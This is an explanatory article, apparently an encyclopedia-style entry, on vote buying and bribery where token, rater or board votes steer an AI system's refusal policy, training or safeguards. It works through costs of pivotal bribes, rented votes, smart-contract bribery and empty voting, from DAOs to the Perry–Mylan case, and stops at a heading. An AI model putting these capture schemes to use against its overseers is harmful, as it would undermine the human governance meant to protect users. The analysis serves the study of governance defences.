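# Vote buying and bribery markets when influence over an AI system can be purchased

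## What it means to buy a vote over an AI system

Vote buying means giving someone a benefit in exchange for how, or whether, they vote. It is best known from public elections, but it also happens in company meetings and blockchain-based organisations, and it can happen wherever a vote decides something that a person with money cares about. This now includes some AI systems, whose builders let token holders, members, users or hired raters decide part of how the system behaves. Several of the instruments that give them this influence have a market price.

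A governance parameter is a setting of an AI system that a vote or a comparable procedure can change. "Vote" here includes a ballot in a formal election, a stake (tokens that someone locks up in return for influence), a share in a company, and a rating that a developer later uses for training. Six parameters cover most of what a buyer could want.

| Governance parameter | What it settles | What a buyer might want |
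|---|---|---|
| Refusal policy | Which requests the model turns down | A supplement seller wants the model to recommend unproven cures |
| Reward weights | How much each quality counts when training scores the model's answers | An advertising firm wants time spent chatting to count for more than accuracy |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | A retailer wants its brand among the default suggestions |
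| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | A political party wants its own pamphlets in the mix |
| Release of weights | Whether outsiders may download the model itself | A competitor wants a free copy |
| Seats on an oversight body | Who can overrule or dismiss the people in charge | An investor wants a member who will not delay a launch |

Only some decisions in AI development suit a vote. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, rule out low-level design choices such as the number of layers in a network, and doubt that a community could give useful input on the huge datasets used in early training. They see more room for outside input on fine-tuning data, the model's values and, up to a point, the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. Outsiders may also have a commercial or political interest in these decisions, and so a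 reason to pay for votes.

### Votes that already steer AI systems

Botto, an AI artist conceived by Mario Klingemann, is a working example. It generates as many as 70,000 images a week. According to Botto's documentation, a "taste model" trained on the community's earlier votes then picks 350 images for the community to vote on. Members vote with points, which they earn by staking the project's token or owning certain NFTs (unique digital collectibles), according to Botto's guide to the process. A downvote helps train the system away from work of that type. Anyone who can afford the tokens can therefore buy some influence over what the system learns. *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (2026) reports that training does not follow voting points alone, so the extent of that influence is unclear. Money can also affect votes when nobody offers a bribe. Klingemann conceded that voters may be torn between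 their own taste and what they expect to sell, Fortune (2025) reported.

In other projects, votes affect the AI system less directly. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty prompts. The researchers compared these rankings with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and turned some of the disagreements into proposed amendments. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. Someone who had bribed every rater would still have needed the reviewers to approve the resulting amendments.

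Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, ran something closer to a real election. They gave voting tokens to 114 American internet users, who chose among four options for how a language model should interpret political video, such as a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Some groups had equal voting power and others a 20/80 split, and the voting method significantly affected the outcome. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, propose community-owned models whose values reflect members' opinions "as weighted by the stake", so a larger stake would buy more influence over a model's values. This remains a plan, and the project's first model, Dobby, was trained on data that a small campaign had collected without any automated voting.

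Votes over AI settings are still rare. Allen and colleagues conclude that community governance of alignment has been "explored but not put into practice". They find that when blockchain projects that serve AI hold votes, these mostly concern the network's technical rules rather than the models. Much of the evidence on purchasable votes comes from bodies that govern money, above all decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run as programs on a blockchain and whose members decide by voting. Finance is perhaps their most successful use, according to *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025), with members voting on matters such as interest rates and risk limits. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined treasuries of all DAOs at more than $22 billion in August 2024. Applying lessons from treasuries to models takes some care,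 because a buyer can count the money in a treasury, while the value of a changed refusal policy depends on who is buying.

### A DAO with ten holders

A hypothetical decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) sets the refusal policy of a chatbot. It has issued 1,000 governance tokens, which are tradable digital assets that carry one vote each and sell for $10 each. Ada holds 250 tokens, Ben holds 150, and eight others, including Cy and Dee, hold 75 each. Balietti and colleagues note that one vote per token is the most common scheme in real DAOs.

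Someone proposes to loosen the policy. Ada and Cy vote against, with 325 tokens between them. Ben and Dee vote in favour, with 225. The other six holders do nothing, and the proposal fails.

This DAO has a quorum of 400 tokens, which means a vote does not count if fewer are cast. The 550 tokens cast are enough. If only Ben and Dee had voted, their 225 tokens would have fallen short. The quorum is meant to stop a few people from deciding matters when turnout is low. It does less against a buyer, because bought votes count towards it too.

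The cost of control is the least a buyer must spend to decide a given vote. A majority of all tokens, 501, would settle any question and cost $5,010 at the market price, but reversing this result takes fewer. With 101 tokens from the silent holders, for $1,010, the buyer wins by 326 to 325. Buying from opponents is cheaper because each vote that switches sides takes one from the opposition and adds one to the buyer's total, so 51 tokens are enough. If Cy alone switches, the proposal passes by 300 to 250, which makes Cy a pivotal voter, someone whose ballot changes the outcome.

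Low turnout has the same effect in larger bodies. Fábrega and colleagues describe a vote in which half of the tokens are not used and voters other than the "whales", the largest holders, favour the proposal by two to one. Whales with 12.6% of all tokens can still defeat it. The other active voters hold 37.4%, split roughly into 24.9% for and 12.5% against, and the whales raise the opposition to 25.1%.

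Many DAOs respond to voter apathy by letting holders delegate their votes to someone else. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) calls these delegates "DAO politicians". Suppose three of the silent holders delegate to Cy, who now casts 300 votes and brings the opposition's total to 550. A buyer who collected all 225 votes that remain unused would still lose, but one who won over Cy would win by 525 to 250. Cy casts 30% of the votes but owns only 7.5% of the tokens.

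Delegation can therefore make bribery harder or easier. Fábrega and colleagues reach the same result in general form, finding that delegation tends to decentralise a DAO by breaking up the large bloc of non-voters, unless one delegate grows too big. They add that a briber has to corrupt many small holders in a decentralised DAO, but only a few large players in a centralised one. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) likewise counts bribery among the attacks that work best where a few hold most of the voting power.

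Tokens change hands while a vote is open, so the DAO also has to decide whose balance counts. It uses a snapshot, a record of all balances at a set moment. If the snapshot falls on Monday and voting closes on Friday, someone who sells tokens on Tuesday can still vote with them, and the new owner can't. A vote buyer therefore needs to own the tokens only at the time of the snapshot. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* explains that CarbonVote, an early poll of holders of the cryptocurrency Ether, took its snapshot at the end instead, so a vote buyer had to keep the coins until voting closed.

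### Buying the token, renting the vote, paying for the ballot

Suppose the buyer succeeds, the looser policy leads to a scandal, and the token falls from $10 to $6. Who bears the loss depends on what the buyer bought.

If the buyer bought 101 tokens outright, they lose $404 on them, which is a weak deterrent. The other holders lose $3,596 between them, and a supplement seller who expects the new policy to bring in more than $404 will go ahead anyway. A buyer who sells right after the snapshot avoids even the $404 loss. This is a form of empty voting, in which a voter has more voting power than economic stake in the organization.

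An owner who rents out a vote keeps the token but lets someone else decide how to vote for a while. At a rent of, say, 10 cents a vote, 101 votes cost $10.10, which is the most the buyer can lose. The owners collect the $10.10 but bear the $404 loss. This is a terrible deal for them if their votes decide the outcome, but an owner who does not usually vote has little reason to think they will. Hacking Distributed observes that people who do not vote may be ideal targets.

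The buyer can also pay a holder for a single ballot without acquiring the tokens or the voting rights. Cy stands to lose $300 on 75 tokens, so Cy has no reason to accept less than $300 if Cy knows that this ballot will decide the outcome. If Cy believes the result is already settled, $5 may be enough. Delegation makes matters worse, because the three holders who trusted Cy with their votes lose $900 and receive none of the bribe.

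This arithmetic leaves out the chatbot's users. If someone is harmed by following bad medical advice, the token price doesn't reflect their loss, however the buyer got the votes. In a DAO that manages its members' money, by contrast, most of the harm falls on people who had a vote. A paid rater who takes a bribe may hold no tokens, and risks only their job.

### Why vote buying usually fails in public elections

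Vote buying has a long history in politics, but it rarely works like an ordinary market. Hacking Distributed gives three reasons. Vote buying is a crime in most places. The ballot is secret, so a voter can take a bribe and still vote as she likes. And a voter who keeps her side of the bargain can't be sure the buyer will pay, since neither can take the other to court.

Public votes and automatic payment remove the last two obstacles to vote buying. Most DAOs publish every ballot, so the buyer can check how the seller voted. A smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out its terms without a trusted intermediary, can hold the bribe and release it once the seller has voted as agreed. If voters can change their votes before voting closes, the contract can wait until then to pay.

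Hacking Distributed presents such a contract, built to show that it could work against CarbonVote. Holders deposit their Ether and receive one VOTECOIN token for each coin. The contract votes "yes" with the whole deposit, and afterwards anyone holding VOTECOIN can exchange it for the original Ether plus the bribe. Neither side has to trust the other. A seller who worries about what Ether will be worth after the vote can sell the VOTECOIN in the meantime to someone indifferent to the outcome, who then bears the risk of a bad decision.

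Criminal law still restrains vote buying, but much less effectively, because participants use pseudonyms and live under different jurisdictions. Fábrega and colleagues add that buying votes is increasingly legal in proxy voting, where someone votes on a shareholder's behalf, and may well be legal in DAOs too.

Checking identities can ensure that each person has one vote, however rich they are, but verified voters can sell their votes as easily as anonymous voters can. A secret ballot would help more, provided it is receipt-free, meaning that voters cannot prove to anyone how they voted. But buyers can use secrecy too. A Dark DAO buys votes automatically while concealing who sold them and how many.

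*Who Chooses the Artwork?* reports that Botto's votes on project decisions are public, while its weekly votes on images take place inside an app that outsiders cannot inspect. Someone who paid members for their weekly votes would therefore have trouble checking how they voted. But the same person could stake tokens and cast the votes directly, and ballot secrecy would not prevent this.

One obstacle specific to AI is that winning a vote may not change the model. When a DAO votes to move money, the contract can move it, but a model that runs on a company's servers changes only if somebody retrains it or rewrites its instructions. Some participants in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues doubted that anyone would. Allen and colleagues treat this gap as a defect and suggest that developers put down a deposit, which they would lose if they failed to prove that they had trained the model as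 the vote required. The techniques for such proofs are still far from what the largest models would need. For now, the gap weakens honest and bought votes alike, and making votes binding would also make them worth more to a buyer.

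## How a committee can be bought for almost nothing

In the ten-holder DAO, Cy would want $300 for a ballot Cy knew was decisive, and perhaps $5 for one that made no difference. A buyer can exploit this difference with a pivotal bribe, which promises a large sum for a decisive ballot and a trivial sum for any other. In theory, the buyer can win a vote that every voter wants the buyer to lose, without ever having to pay the large sum.

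In a simple example, a board of 101 members decides by simple majority whether to loosen an AI system's safeguards. Each member would lose $1,000 if the change passed, so without outside money it fails. A buyer then offers every member $1,001 for a yes vote that decides the outcome, $1 for any other yes vote, and nothing for a no vote.

| Yes votes among the other 100 members | This member votes yes | This member votes no |
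|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer: the change fails either way | $1 | $0 |
| Exactly 50: this member decides | $1,001 − $1,000 = $1 | $0 |
| 51 or more: the change passes either way | $1 − $1,000 = −$999 | −$1,000 |

Voting yes leaves a member $1 better off in every row, whatever the others do, which makes it a strictly dominant choice. If all 101 members follow this reasoning, the change passes, and nobody is pivotal because 100 votes would also have passed it. The buyer owes $101, and each member ends up $999 worse off. The bill is large only if exactly 51 members vote yes, because each of them is then pivotal and is owed $1,001, for a total of $51,051, compared with $52 if one more member votes yes.

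In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2004) illustrates the scheme with three neighbours who jointly own a green area and a developer who wants to build on it. He proves that it works on committees of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. In the journal version, Dal Bó (2007) gives as a key condition that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. A lone official who stood to lose $1,000 would want at least $1,000, so the whole board is cheaper to corrupt than one such official. A buyer who expected to make only $102 from the change would still come out ahead, while the members would lose $101,000.

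The scheme depends on the $1,000 that the buyer promises but never has to pay. If the buyer offered only a flat $1 for any yes vote, the board could settle at 50 yes votes and 51 no votes. The 50 would each collect $1 and the change would fail. None of the 51 would switch, because switching would pass the change and cost them $999. With the larger promise, the vote would not settle there, because any of the 51 could switch and come out $1 ahead.

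### Bribing voters who are paid to agree

Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a closely related scheme, which he credits to Andrew Miller. Its target was SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which users vote on whether a statement is true and earn a reward, P, for siding with the majority. Even voters who don't care about the outcome vote honestly, because they expect everyone else to.

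Suppose 101 raters judge which of two chatbot answers is more accurate, and the developer pays $10 to each rater who agrees with the majority. A buyer promises $11 to everyone who picks the worse answer, payable only if the better one wins. If most of the other raters pick the better answer, a rater earns $10 for agreeing with them and $11 for picking the worse one. If most of the others pick the worse answer, a rater earns $10 for agreeing and nothing for picking the better one. If the others split evenly, either choice earns $10. Picking the worse answer therefore never earns a rater less, and if everyone does it, the buyer pays nothing and the developer still pays the $10 rewards. If the attack fails, at most 50 raters have picked the worse answer, so the buyer owes at most $550.

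In a defence that Buterin attributes to Paul Sztorc, voters put down a large deposit, and the minority loses more of it the closer the vote is. With $500 at stake in a near-tie, the buyer would have to promise $511 instead of $11, and show that they had $25,550 available. Buterin also considers letting each round of voting decide who deserved the reward in the previous round, but an attacker who pays to corrupt one distant round gives voters a reason to cooperate with the attacker in all the earlier ones.

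### Would the scheme survive contact with a real board?

The buyer has to convince members that the $51,051 would be paid if it came due. A buyer who valued the change at $20,000 would rather break the promise than pay that much, and a member who foresaw this would no longer feel safe casting the deciding vote. A reputation for paying can help, and Dal Bó gives the example of a corporation that deals with changing legislatures over decades. Buterin adds the options of a trusted escrow provider or a smart contract. A deposit of $51,051 covers every possible tally, and if all 101 members vote yes, the buyer gets back $50,950. At 5% annual interest, tying up the money for a week costs about $49. Poor buyers can't raise the deposit, but rich ones can do so easily. The buyer also doesn't have to convince every member, since anyone who puts the chance of casting the deciding vote below one in a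 thousand should take the $1 even without believing the larger promise.

An agreement to refuse the bribe would not hold, because voting yes remains the better choice for each member after the meeting. The best plan for the board as a whole is for 50 members to vote yes, collect their dollars and let the change fail, but the change passes if even one of the others also votes yes to earn a dollar. Buterin finds the same flaw in plans to split the vote so that voters collect the attacker's money and still defeat the attack.

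A binding pact can raise the price if enough members join. If 50 members irrevocably commit to voting no, the remaining 51 are all pivotal and the buyer must pay the full $51,051. If only 49 commit, the buyer can bribe the other 52 at $1 each, so the fiftieth signature adds $50,999 to the price. Dal Bó shows that members who can fine one another for voting yes can raise the price as far as they like, provided they sign before the buyer arrives, have enough money and can enforce the fines. He suggests that this is one reason legislators form parties. The smart contracts that make a bribe credible could also enforce a pact, but somebody has to organise it before there is any sign of a buyer.

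The members could also change the voting rule. Under unanimity every yes vote is pivotal, so the buyer's cost rises to $101,101. Dal Bó examines a constitution that lets a committee hear the offers and then switch to unanimity by secret ballot. The buyer can no longer win for free. But if the switch itself needs unanimous support, the buyer can pay one member about $1,000 to block it. Letting any single member demand the switch prevents this, but it also gives every member a veto over everything.

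A rival can block the change for only $102 by offering 51 members $2 each to vote no, which makes voting no worth $1 more to them than voting yes in every row of the table. The original buyer would still owe $50 to the members who voted yes. The buyer can respond with a higher offer, so the price now depends on how much the two sides are willing to spend. Dal Bó concedes that free capture disappears once buyers compete, but adds that it can survive if entering the contest costs even a little. There may also be no rival. Buterin's attacker strikes many parties at once so that no single victim has a strong reason to fight back, and the users of a chatbot are in much the same position.

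Guilt and damage to reputation hinder the scheme more, because a member suffers them for voting yes whether or not the vote is decisive. If each member would pay $20 to avoid being seen to vote yes, the buyer has to add $20 to every offer. The cheapest plan is then to approach 52 members, for a total of $1,092. If each member would pay $1,000, the same plan would cost $52,052. Dal Bó infers that public voting can protect a legislature whose members answer to well-informed constituents, and that secrecy is better for voters who answer to nobody. By this reasoning, many DAOs are poorly set up to resist bribery, because their ballots are public but their pseudonymous token holders have no constituents. Delegates have more to lose, because they need people to keep assigning votes to them.

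Some evidence suggests that conscience or caution matters in practice. Buterin points out that the same logic applies to Bitcoin, where miners at the time earned 25 bitcoins for extending the winning branch of the blockchain. By that logic, an attacker could have won over every miner by promising 25.01 bitcoins for extending a rival branch, payable only if that branch lost. Bitcoin survived, and Buterin suggests that there may be enough altruism to leave attackers unsure of success.

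### When two buyers compete

A buyer with a rival may need far more than a bare majority. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows that a larger coalition is generally cheaper to buy if the losing buyer always gets a last chance to attack the winner's coalition. Voters in the model care about how they vote, whatever the outcome, so whether they are pivotal doesn't affect their choice.

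Suppose a company wants to loosen the safeguards, and a charity would pay up to $10,200 to keep them. The company makes its offers first and the charity moves last. For simplicity, assume the 101 board members do not mind which way they vote. If the company buys 51 votes, the charity needs to win back only one, so the company must pay $10,200 for each, or $520,200 in all. If it buys 61, the charity must win back 11, so about $927 each is enough, for a total of roughly $56,600. If it buys all 101, the charity must win back 51, so $200 each is enough, for a total of $20,200, which is 96% less than the cost of buying 51.

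Resistance among the voters limits this. If each member also needed $1,000 to overcome a dislike of voting yes, every extra vote would cost the company at least that much, and the cheapest coalition would have 73 members and cost about $105,400. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) identified an error in the original condition for when a bare majority is cheapest, and *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (Groseclose and Snyder, 2000) corrected it by adding an assumption. The arithmetic here does not depend on that condition.

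In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019), students in Zurich played two buyers competing for seven votes. First movers bought supermajorities, and they mostly bought fewer votes when the voters were more hostile, as the theory predicts. The exact number of bribes often differed from the prediction. Where winning was most expensive but still profitable, about a third of first movers offered nothing. A computer cast the votes and always took the better deal, so the experiment tested how buyers reason but didn't measure how willing people are to sell.

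The kind of payment matters as much as the order of the offers. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models two buyers who keep outbidding each other until neither changes the result, which removes the advantage of moving last. With an upfront payment, the buyer pays for the vote itself and owes the money even after losing. The weaker buyer expects to lose and so has no reason to bid, and the stronger one wins for at most the smallest unit of money per vote. On the 101-member board, with bids in cents, that is at most 51 cents. With a campaign promise, the buyer pays only after winning, whichever way the recipient voted. Bidding costs the loser nothing, so the loser keeps going up to the full value of the prize, and the winner has to beat that offer after allowing for what the voters already prefer.

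In an example with three voters, two favour party X, by 3.1 and 2.1, and the third favours party Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y, and bids are in whole units. If the parties promise payments, they compete for the voter who favours X by 2.1. Y offers 3 and X counters with 1, then Y raises its offer to 4 and X raises its offer to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth to it, so X wins. If the parties pay upfront instead, Y offers 1 per vote, X sees that it would be outbid, and Y wins. The winner changes because voters' preferences don't affect the result when votes are bought upfront.

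A buyer who offers DAO members 10 cents per vote is making an upfront payment, while a supplement seller who promises all of them a share of next year's sales if the refusal policy changes is making a campaign promise. The campaign promise would probably pay members more and give their opinions more weight. Dekel and colleagues assume that voters ignore their chance of casting the deciding vote and that each buyer knows roughly what the other would pay. They note that payments for votes in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot were reportedly small. This fits their model, but votes would also be cheap simply because one vote rarely decides anything.

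### One price for every yes vote

Members of a real board would not all lose $1,000, and they would not know one another's losses. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) gives each member a private loss drawn at random from a known range. The buyer must guarantee that the change passes and can offer a member only a flat bribe for voting yes.

They begin with three members, two of whom must agree. Suppose each member's loss from voting yes is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1,000. A buyer who bribes only two members needs both votes, and to be sure of getting them must offer each member $1,000, for a total of $2,000. Bribing all three is much cheaper, because each member then compares the bribe with the loss multiplied by the chance that their vote is decisive. Suppose members accept whenever their loss is below a cutoff,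 a fraction *v* of $1,000. One member's vote is decisive if exactly one of the other two accepts, which happens with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). A member whose loss is right at the cutoff therefore has an expected loss of 2*v*²(1 − *v*) × $1,000. This is highest at *v* = 2/3, where it equals 8/27 of $1,000, or about $296. If the buyer offers each member slightly more than that, a member at any cutoff would prefer to accept, so no cutoff can leave some members refusing. All three accept, for a total of about $889.

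If a proposal needs *m* votes, the cheapest way to guarantee it passes is to bribe at least 1.5*m* − 1 members, or every member if the committee is smaller than that. This assumes that members vote simultaneously and that bribed members all follow the same strategy. The 101-member board needs 51 votes, so the buyer should bribe at least 76 members. If members' losses range evenly from zero to $1,000, the buyer should bribe all 101. The formula then gives about $40 each, or $4,040 in total, while guaranteeing the result through only 51 members would take $51,000. The extra bribes save money because they make each member less likely to cast the deciding vote.

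This buyer pays $4,040, while Dal Bó's pays $101, because Louis-Sidois and Musolff exclude any payment that depends on how the other members voted. Their buyer therefore cannot offer more for a decisive vote. They also assume that, when several stable outcomes are possible, the members reach the one in which the change is most likely to fail. A flat $1 offer is then not enough, because the board can settle at 50 yes votes and 51 no votes. Dal Bó's buyer prevents this outcome by promising $1,001 for a decisive vote, which he never has to pay. A buyer limited to flat bribes can prevent it only by paying everyone more.

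The two analyses agree when they allow the same kinds of payment. When Dal Bó restricts the buyer to flat bribes and gives all members the same known loss, the price jumps to full compensation for a bare majority, just over $51,000 here. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find the matching result for three members with identical losses when they let members follow different strategies. The price in a real organisation depends largely on whether the buyer can see the tally and tie payment to it, as the public ballots of most DAOs allow.

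### Larger boards, mixed opinions and rival bidders

Enlarging a committee protects it less than one would expect. Under the pivotal bribe, each added member raises the bill by $1, although the sum the buyer must be able to show grows in proportion to the committee's size. With flat bribes and private losses, a board of 401 would cost about $8,000 to capture. That is twice the price for a board of 101, while the harm is nearly four times as great. These figures assume that each added member brings a new loss, but spreading tokens more widely divides the same stake among more people. If 401 holders shared the total loss that 101 had borne, the price would fall to about $2,000.

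*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about blockchain miners. A small miner's choice barely affects whether an attack succeeds, and most of the damage falls on others. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) finds that the risk of systemic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralised. The briber has more people to reach, but each costs less to bribe, and a public smart contract can reach them all with one offer.

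Private differences between members also help a buyer who uses flat bribes. If every member were known to lose exactly $500, the board could hold out at 50 yes votes and 51 no votes, and a guarantee would cost $25,500. When losses vary between zero and $1,000, the average is still $500 but the price is only $4,040, because members cannot predict who will accept and so cannot coordinate on a blocking majority. But the buyer has to approach more people, which makes the scheme harder to hide. Letting members vote in turn does not solve the problem, since Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that it raises the price in small committees but lowers it in large ones.

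A rival bidder can make capture very expensive or leave it almost free, depending on the rules. The rival raises the price most when it can bid last, or when it can make promises that it pays only if they succeed. In a three-member contest that Fehrler and Schneider solved by computer, the buyer who wanted change had to spend 5 when the defender could respond, but offered only 2.25 on average when both bid at the same time. A DAO that closes its votes at a fixed time probably favours whoever can bid in the final minutes. Bidding last protects a refusal policy only if someone will pay to keep it, and the users whom a looser policy would harm may not know about the vote.

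## Shareholder votes without the shares, from Mylan to the AI companies

In the models described so far, a buyer has to pay the voters. But in 2004 a New York hedge fund obtained nearly a tenth of the votes in Mylan, a large drug company, without making a deal with any of its shareholders.

The fund, Perry Corp., owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals, a maker of branded medicines. On 26 July 2004 Mylan Laboratories, a large maker of generic drugs, agreed to buy King for 0.9 of a Mylan share per King share, which was worth 61% more than King's market price. King's shares rose and Mylan's fell, and the shareholders of both companies still had to approve the merger. *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2007) puts Perry's stake at seven million King shares. *In the Matter of Perry Corp* (2009), an order by the US stock market regulator, the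 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives fuller figures of 4.3 million shares just before the offer and 8.6 million at the peak in November.

In September an activist investor disclosed that he held 6.8% of Mylan and would fight the merger. Perry set out to offset his votes with its own. It acquired 26.6 million Mylan shares, or 9.89% of the company, but did not want to lose money if their price fell.

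### Votes at 22 cents each

Perry bought 5.6 million of the shares on the open market and offset them with short sales. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. If Mylan's price fell, Perry would lose money on the shares it owned and make the same amount on its short sales.

The other 21 million shares came through two banks. The banks borrowed Mylan shares from investors and sold them to Perry, which gained the votes. Perry and the banks then signed equity swaps, contracts that pass gains and losses on a share from one party to another. If Mylan's price fell, the banks would pay Perry the difference, and if it rose, Perry would pay the banks. Neither side could gain or lose from a change in the price. The investors who had lent the shares still bore that risk but no longer had the votes.

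The shares were worth about $492 million. After allowing for interest Perry earned, the SEC put the total cost at $5.76 million, or about 22 cents per vote on shares worth $18.50 each. If the merger had closed on 11 November, Perry's $20.4 million paper loss on its original King shares would have become a $21.3 million profit on its enlarged position.

Perry traded abroad or after 6:30 in the evening, when purchases did not show up in the public price feed. King's shares traded for less than the 0.9 Mylan shares each would become, because investors doubted that the merger would happen. After the activist announced his opposition, this gap widened from $3.26 to $5.19 per share. Perry was still buying King shares to profit from the gap, and secrecy protected that profit because news of a large block of votes for the merger would have narrowed it.

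A simplified merger shows why Perry's interests were opposed to those of Mylan's other shareholders. The acquirer has 100 shares worth $20 each, and the target has 100 shares worth $10 each. The merger creates no new value, so the combined company is worth $3,000 whatever the terms. A fair price is half an acquirer share for each target share. An investor owns ten shares in each company.

| Acquirer shares paid per target share | Value of a share after the merger | Gain per target share | Loss per acquirer share | Investor's total gain, unhedged | Investor's total gain with the acquirer shares hedged |
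|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $15.79 | $4.21 | $4.21 | $0 | $42.11 |
| 1.2 | $13.64 | $6.36 | $6.36 | $0 | $63.64 |

Without the hedge, the investor owns a tenth of each company and has no reason to care about the price. The hedge leaves the investor with the same ten votes but a reason to want the acquirer to pay as much as possible. In the real case, Perry had also sold Mylan shares short against its King shares, which fixed its profit at the offered terms if the merger went through. A higher offer would have added to that profit.

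Mylan's shareholders never voted on the merger. Hu and Black report that the company abandoned it because of accounting problems at King, so nobody knows whether Perry's votes would have decided the outcome. Five years later, Perry settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC had criticised the strategy as vote buying, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Charges Perry Capital with Disclosure Violations*, but it charged Perry only with disclosing its stake too late. The penalty was $150,000, or just over half a cent per vote.

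### Empty voters and hidden owners

Hu and Black coined the term "empty voting" in *The New Vote Buying* (2006). They subtract hedges when they measure a voter's economic stake. The stake can be negative when the voter's other assets are included, as it was for Perry, which held King shares.

The opposite pattern is hidden ownership, in which an investor has a larger economic stake than its votes reflect but can get the matching votes when needed. Perry also did this, in New Zealand. In 2001 it sold 31 million shares of the company Rubicon to two dealers and took out swaps that gave it the gains and losses on the same number of shares. It then reported that it no longer held 5% of the company, the threshold for disclosure. The dealers needed to hold the shares to hedge the swaps, so Perry could count on getting them back. In July 2002, just before a shareholder meeting, it ended the swaps,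 took back the shares and held 16% of the company. The New Zealand courts upheld its decision not to disclose the stake earlier.

An investor who holds swaps may not be able to get the votes if the dealer has other plans for the shares. In 2006 the hedge fund Pershing Square wanted to vote against a buyout of Sears Canada but could not obtain the shares behind its swaps. The bank that held the shares was working for the bidder, which had adjusted its offer to suit the tax plans of that bank and another. The Ontario Securities Commission stopped both banks from voting, and the buyout narrowly failed.

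Perry bought shares and hedged them with swaps and short sales. Shareholders can also hedge with options. In a collar, the shareholder buys protection against a large fall and pays for it by giving up any large gain. Hu and Black cite research by Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon, who found that American senior executives who used collars covered 36% of their holdings on average and cut their economic stake by a quarter, while keeping the same votes.

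A cheaper method is to borrow shares over the record date, the company's version of a DAO's snapshot. The borrower passes any dividends to the lender and returns the shares after that date, but can still vote at the meeting. DAO members can rent out votes in much the same way. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of British Land, a large property company. It borrowed another 8% just before the record date and cast over 9% of the votes for a plan to break the company up. In many circumstances, a US Federal Reserve rule bars lending shares for voting.

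A borrower can also bet on the harm the votes will do, and this tactic works with tokens too. In Hong Kong in 2006, a parent company offered to buy out the minority shareholders of Henderson Investment at a premium. Holders of about 2.5% of the shares could block the deal, and 2.7% voted against it. The share price fell 17%. Apparently a hedge fund had borrowed shares, voted them against the buyout and then sold them short, knowing before anyone else that the deal would fail.

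By 2008 Hu and Black had collected more than 80 examples of such separations in over 20 countries, reported in *Equity and Debt Decoupling and Empty Voting II*. Managers had learned the technique too. A Hungarian firm under threat of takeover bought back 40% of its stock and, because a company cannot vote its own shares, lent it to friendly banks that could vote it.

### Why a borrowed vote can cost nothing

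In *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, Christoffersen, Geczy, Musto and Reed (2007) studied the price of votes in the US share-lending market. They found that votes traded actively around record dates, at an average price of zero. Perry's 22 cents was high by comparison, but Perry was secretly buying a tenth of a company's votes.

This is hard to reconcile with the voting premium, the extra amount that investors pay for a share with a vote over a similar share without one. Studies of companies that issue both kinds usually find a positive premium on average. *The Voting Premium* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2026) shows that both findings can be true. In their model, a large shareholder buys shares from small ones before a vote. The small shareholders who disagree with him most place the lowest value on their shares, so they sell the most. His purchases therefore give him more votes and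 leave fewer opponents among the remaining shareholders, and the share price can include a premium for this influence. Yet when votes trade separately, as in share lending, their price can be zero.

They also distinguish the value of one more vote from the value of all a shareholder's votes. Once the large shareholder has bought enough votes to probably decide the outcome, another vote is worth nothing to him, even though his votes together may be worth a great deal. So a price of zero is not evidence that the votes are harmless.

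Hu and Black make a similar point from the seller's side. They use the Shapley value, which measures how often a voter would be pivotal if voters joined a coalition in random order. If one shareholder has 40% of the votes and thousands of small holders split the rest, the large holder has two thirds of the power. Each of the small holders' votes has 56% of the power it would have if nobody held a large block. If the large holder reaches 50%, the small holders' votes have no power. Small holders who see a buyer accumulating votes therefore have a reason to sell quickly, while their votes are still worth something.

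### The case for letting votes trade

Cheap votes may end up with the people who know most about the company. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies has little reason to study each proposal, and loses nothing by lending its vote to someone who has. Consistent with this, Christoffersen and colleagues found more vote trading at companies that had performed badly, especially when the vote was close. Trading was also associated with support for shareholders' proposals and opposition to management's.

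Laxey is an example of what the defenders have in mind. With 1% of British Land, it would have borne the whole cost of a campaign and received 1% of any benefit. Borrowed votes gave it enough weight to make the effort worthwhile. Hu and Black take no view on whether the break-up would have benefited other shareholders. They also cite Henry Manne's older argument that a market in votes would let capable managers challenge poor ones without first raising the money to buy the company.

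But cheap votes help looters just as much. Perry was about as well informed as an investor could be, and it would have used its knowledge against Mylan's other shareholders. Better information improves the result only if the voter gains when the company does. The formal models that favour vote trading do not settle this, because they assume a public contest with a fixed deadline, whereas Perry bought in secret.

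Hu and Black assume for their analysis that a company's goal is to make its shareholders richer. By that standard, borrowing votes to loosen a chatbot's safeguards would count as a success if profits rose, regardless of the effect on users.

### What Delaware's courts allow

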